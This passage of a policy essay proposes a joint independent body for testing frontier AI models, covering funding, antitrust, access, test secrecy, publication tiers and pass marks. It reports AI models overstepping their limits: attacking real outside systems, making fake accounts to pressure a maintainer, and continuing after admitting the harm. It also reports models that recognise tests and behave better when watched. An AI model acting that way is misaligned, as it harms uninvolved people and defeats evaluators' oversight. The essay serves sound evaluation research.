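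The developers would still want reassurance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. That objection would be fair if only the six largest developers could afford to pass the evaluator's tests.

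Just Security gives a less hopeful account of the existing tools. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration are no longer in effect, a reply from the agencies can take months, and the notification procedure for joint research rarely suits informal work between laboratories. These problems are smaller for a permanent body, which could show the agencies its charter and contracts and seek a letter once, before it opened. The FTC and the Justice Department may also issue new guidance, since they have opened an inquiry, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) welcomed in comments in May. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

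Congress has considered narrower protection. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a Senate bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, deals with how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier models' risks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. A levy would also reduce the antitrust risk, because developers would pay what the law requires instead of agreeing among themselves who pays what.

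### One body or several

A single evaluator could build expertise and compare every developer's models using the same methods, but it could also make the same mistake about all of them. Several evaluators would catch more errors but would compete for the same few experts. If developers could choose their evaluator, the most lenient one might win the most work.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations before release, with private assessors doing some of the work. It questions whether a private market for assessment is worth building, and suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster than creating an industry of assessors. That may be true, but government assessment leaves the public relying on a sponsor that also promotes AI, and the plan would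 let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

The Health Effects Institute avoids much of this choice by having one board and many research teams. An AI evaluator could do the same, hiring METR for one question and a university laboratory or a security firm for another. The committee would assign the work, so teams could not compete for it by being lenient to developers. For the most important results, the committee could pay a second team from the protected reserve to repeat the test without seeing the first team's results. This would roughly double the cost of those tests and take up more of the scarce experts' time, so the committee could not do it for every model.

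## Running evaluations in a joint body: access, speed, secrecy and publication

Suppose the joint evaluator exists and a developer is about to release a model that can work alone for hours. The evaluator wants to know how often the model, when stuck, attacks people or computer systems unrelated to its task.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

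### The question, the plan and the team

The Health Effects Institute takes its questions from a five-year plan. That is too slow for AI, since a plan written five years ago would have predated ChatGPT. A joint evaluator could instead keep a standing list of questions and revise it every year. It should settle the list before anyone has results from a new model, so that nobody can drop a question because the model does badly on it.

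The testing team then writes its plan, as the institute requires for major projects. The plan specifies which tools the model gets, what counts as an attack, and how many times to run the test. The number of runs matters because attacks may be rare. If a model attacks nobody in n independent runs, its true attack rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

After 300 runs without an attack, the attack rate could still be 1 percent. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, there could be up to 10,000 attacks a day.

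Testers often have to experiment to find out what an AI model can do, so a plan that fixed every instruction in advance would miss things a determined user might discover. The team could experiment freely on one set of tasks, then freeze its method and apply it to a second set it had never used.

The plan also has to stay secret until the tests are over, because a developer that read it could train the model to pass. Krewski's team published its plan before reanalysing the Six Cities data. An AI team could instead give its plan to the review committee and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. Once the plan came out, readers could check it against the fingerprint.

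The institute chooses researchers by open competition, which takes months. If the evaluator held a competition for each new model, the model would be on sale before the competition ended. The evaluator could instead hold one competition a year, give several winning teams standing contracts, and assign one of them within days of receiving a model. The developer would have no say in who tested its model, though new teams would have to wait for the next round.

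### What the testers need to see

For the question about attacks, the team needs two versions of the model. One has the safeguards that customers get, and the other has its hacking filters switched off so that the team can see what the model would attempt if the filters failed. UK AISI switched off these filters for its investigation of the July incident, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It also read each model's full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which developers often show to customers only in summary. Järviniemi and colleagues considered access to the full reasoning crucial to understanding the incident.

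To find out why a model attacks, the testers would also need training records, the results of the developer's earlier tests and staff who are free to talk. Anthropic set a precedent after Claude models separately broke into real systems during four cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. It agreed to let METR investigate with wide access to transcripts, and to let employees share confidential information.

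The institute's right to see all the data behind a study would be valuable here too, because preparing data for outside reviewers can uncover evidence that a company's own search missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 of its transcripts and found three such incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth.

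Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found no further cases as serious. An outside auditor would want to know what the first scan had missed in the other 472 million. Random sampling would not help much, because even if the auditor read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the rate by the formula above could still be as high as one incident per thousand transcripts, or about 470,000 in all. Planting realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan caught would be more useful.

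Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, but evaluators can test a model without taking away a copy of it. They could work on the developer's computers, with a log of everything they copied, under rules like those Krewski's team accepted for the Six Cities data. They would still have to check that the developer had supplied the right model, for example by comparing its answers with those of the public version after release. UK AISI and Anthropic found another useful compromise for the July transcripts, letting a few researchers at each organization read them in full while a larger group saw redacted versions.

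All of this depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that UK AISI had been left out of testing before that model's release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. This came about five weeks after the institute made the July incident public. The two events may be connected, but the timing alone does not show it, and UK AISI did include Mythos 5.1 in its later investigation. A joint evaluator's founding agreement could require every sponsor to provide access before release, so that a refusal would be a breach of contract.

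### Models that recognise a test

Unlike soot particles, AI models may behave differently when someone measures them. UK AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the permitted target was hard to reach, and counted how often eight models instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
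| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models seem much safer than Mythos 5, but their reasoning was also much more likely to mention that the exercise might be a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). That possibility came up in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better test recognition.

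A simple model shows why this matters. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

measured attack rate = m × (1 – r)

where r is the share of tests it recognises and m is its attack rate in the rest. A model that recognises 90 percent of tests and attacks in 10 percent of the others will score 1 percent. So will a model that recognises none and attacks in 1 percent. In ordinary use, the first could be ten times as dangerous.

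A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra described the results from its software tools as fabricated, so it may have attacked because it had concluded that no real person was involved. Its targets were still outside the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models also describe real work as a simulation.

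A joint evaluator could reduce the problem of models recognising tests by building tests from records of real work, or by comparing test results with what the model does after release. The second method would require customers' data and strict privacy rules. Asking the model is not enough. When UK AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified it as an alignment test, far more than its reasoning during the task had suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

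### Review and the developer's reply

When the team finishes, people who had no part in choosing or supervising it review the work, as at the Health Effects Institute. They need more than the final report, because an AI evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts, and other AI systems often do much of the work of running the tests and sorting the results. UK AISI, for example, used Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. An Anthropic model, Opus 5, ran the simulations, and automated classifiers helped sort the results.

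These tools show no sign of favouring Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 did worst. But a fault in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it, as the software error in the 90-city study showed. The review committee should read a random sample of transcripts by hand and have someone repeat part of the test using another company's model to run it. This would cost little compared with the original evaluation.

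The developer then gets a chance to reply. It may know that a tool was broken or that the testers misread a log, so the evaluator should ask before publishing. For example, Anthropic commented on a draft of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but kept all their conclusions, and Anthropic made no redactions.

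However, Anthropic could veto the whole review. It did not, but readers cannot know whether the possibility of a veto made the reviewers write more cautiously. METR's later agreement let it disclose any redactions. A joint evaluator could go further by giving the developer a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to comment. It would publish the reply beside the report, as the institute did when Dockery, Pope and their colleagues answered the reanalysis.

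Developers will often reply that they have already fixed the problem. That may be true, but the fix creates a new version that no outside evaluator has tested. The evaluator should publish the original finding with a note about the fix, then test the new version.

### Years, weeks and days

The institute's methods depend on the subject still existing when the research ends. Evaluators of new models have had far less time. METR had access to OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before the model's release in April 2025. That month the Financial Times reported that some of o3's testers had less than a week, while a person who had tested GPT-4 two years earlier recalled having six months.

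| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| The Health Effects Institute's study of lockdowns and deaths, from call for proposals to report | Almost five years |
| Reanalysis of the Six Cities and American Cancer Society studies | Three years |
| Revised air pollution studies after the software error | Less than a year |
| UK AISI's investigation of the July incident | Less than three months |
| METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents | Eight weeks at first, with possible extension |
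| Government tests under the June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days before release |
| METR's tests of o3 | Three weeks |
| Some other testers of o3 | Less than a week |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the institute, since Chen's team had to collect and analyse records of deaths, while an AI team can run hundreds of tests overnight. But people still have to design the tests and interpret the results carefully, and more computing power will not shorten a disagreement about whether a model understood its instructions.

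The best answer is to split the work between the standing teams and the joint body. The standing teams would run fast tests before release, using methods the joint body had already approved. In a 30-day window, a team might test for two weeks, leaving a week for a short review and another for the developer's reply and publication. The joint body would do the slower work of developing better tests, repeating a sample of the fast ones, and investigating serious incidents or disputed results.

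This division has a drawback, because the fast result will get the press coverage and influence the release decision. If the joint body finds a mistake six months later, customers may have been using a dangerous model in the meantime. The body should label early reports as preliminary and keep a public count of how many later checks overturned. Regulators would learn from a high count that they were allowing too little time.

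Some questions cannot be answered in a month. Whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier, for example, depends on what happens to them over months or years. A body that tested models only before release could not answer this, even if nobody wanted to avoid the question.

### What the public can read

The Health Effects Institute publishes every report in full, but an AI evaluator could not always do so. If a model helped testers plan a biological attack, a full account of where it succeeded would give readers the same help. A report on hacking might reveal a flaw that the software's owner had not fixed. Even harmless test questions lose their value once public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

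Commercial secrets are a different problem because publishing them, for example by describing a training method in detail, may hurt the developer but does not usually endanger the public. Developers may also want to hide results that are merely embarrassing. An evaluator that accepted "confidential" as a reason for redacting all three kinds of information would soon be hiding things it ought to publish.

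METR has been developing ways to review evidence that the public cannot see. For a 2025 pilot, it received both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In another review, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the redactions made for the public version. Such access lets an outsider say whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

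Reviewing redactions does not cover evidence that a developer leaves out of a report altogether. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate.

A joint evaluator could publish in tiers:

| Reader | What they would get |
|---|---|
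| Public | The question, the version tested, the methods in outline, the main results with their uncertainty, the reviewers' commentary and the reason for each redaction |
| Vetted researchers and other evaluators | Test tasks, scoring methods and transcripts, without dangerous instructions or unrepaired flaws |
| Review committee and relevant officials | The full evidence, on secure systems |

The review committee would have to certify that the public summary fairly represented the full evidence, including any evidence against its conclusions. A referee whom both sponsors trusted could rule on disputed redactions. Most commercial secrets lose their value quickly, so each redaction could expire after a year or two unless the referee renewed it. Renewal would be for information that stays sensitive longer, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

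Like the Six Cities reanalysis, tiered publication would probably satisfy many critics but not all. It works only if the public trusts the committee that sees everything, so the sponsors' agreement on the board would matter even more for secret results than for public ones.

### Measuring a model or passing it

The institute takes no policy positions, but the sponsors of an AI evaluator may want it to judge whether a particular model is safe to release. That judgment would determine whether the company can sell the product.

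The science may not support many verdicts yet. UK AISI describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent" and harder than tests of ability, because testers must find out what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave. Jackson and colleagues point out that the European Union, in its code of practice for AI, asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, although experts do not agree on what these are. Engineers who assess nuclear plants can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose model.

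Even with a good test, somebody has to choose the pass mark. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may attack outsiders in no more than 5 percent of the standard exercises, and the model does so in 12 of 300 runs. The measured rate is 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 7 percent. The model passes if the regulator uses the measured rate and fails if the regulator requires the whole range to be below 5 percent. The choice between these rules depends on how much risk people will accept, so it cannot be settled by statistics alone.

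A body that takes no policy positions could still apply a pass mark set by someone else. It would report the 4 percent and the range, and the regulator's rule would determine whether the system passed. Kalkar and colleagues similarly say that evaluators should check a system against established requirements but not decide which risks warrant regulation.

This line is not sharp, because whoever designs the exercises also influences how hard they are to pass. A model might pass on tasks that last one hour and fail on tasks that last ten. To keep the responsibility clear, the regulator should formally adopt a particular version of the test along with the pass mark, after hearing from the evaluator about the test's weaknesses. Developers should not set the mark themselves. Anthropic's August report includes sections on changes to the company's own thresholds for automated AI research and for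 novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold may be sensible as knowledge improves, but a company that can move the mark may be tempted to do so when its model gets close.

METR's reviews suggest that an evaluator can judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions without declaring the models dangerous. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on an internal survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The Health Effects Institute's Review Committee makes the same sort of judgment when it writes that a study's data are too weak to support the researchers' conclusions. While evaluation methods remain immature, such judgments may be the most useful thing a joint evaluator could offer.

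Any verdict would also cover only the version tested, and developers update models too often for a full evaluation each time. The evaluator could repeat a short, fixed set of tests after small updates and do the full evaluation for new models, or whenever the short tests gave a noticeably different result. Regulators can still learn something about soot from a 1993 air pollution study, but they could learn little about a model released in 2027 from a 2026 score for Mythos 5. A better testing method would still be useful for later models.

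### The July incident as a case for reanalysis

The UK AISI incident would be a good first case for the joint body's slower work. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and some safety filters off, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

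UK AISI and Anthropic each published an account on October 23. UK AISI's focused on the attack on the software project. Its researchers took the notes that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

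After about four additions, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every run that UK AISI observed, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked after acknowledging, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

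Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning". It often justified its attack with poor evidence that the maintainer was simulated, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same attack closely and also covered the other eight runs in which the model had gone out of bounds. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarizes Anthropic's account as describing severe overreach and dishonesty. Both Anthropic and UK AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts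 to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they recognized the test. UK AISI says only that it cannot rule out test recognition.

The agreement between the accounts is encouraging, but the two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between teams working independently. UK AISI also had a reason to emphasize the model's faults, because it had left the internet connected, although its researchers acknowledge that secure test environments are essential. Anthropic had trained the model and would benefit if people believed that its newer training had solved the problem.

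A third party with full data could first check that the transcripts were complete, including those of the 34 runs in which neither organization reported unsanctioned actions. It could then repeat UK AISI's simulations with different software. UK AISI suspects that training that rewards finishing a task contributed to the attack, but it lacked the training records to check. Anthropic has those records and may also have copies of its models from before and after each training change. If attacks became rarer after a particular change, even in tests the models showed no sign of recognising, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

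UK AISI is already sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR has some experience with such reviews. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, into a case in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face. But METR also has a team in Anthropic's offices, at Anthropic's invitation. A joint body could appoint reviewers whom both UK AISI and Anthropic accepted, include some known critics of each, and get both to agree on the tests before seeing the results.

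Even then, the question that puzzled UK AISI in August might remain unanswered. The best evidence of what the model understood is its own written reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no clear way to verify.
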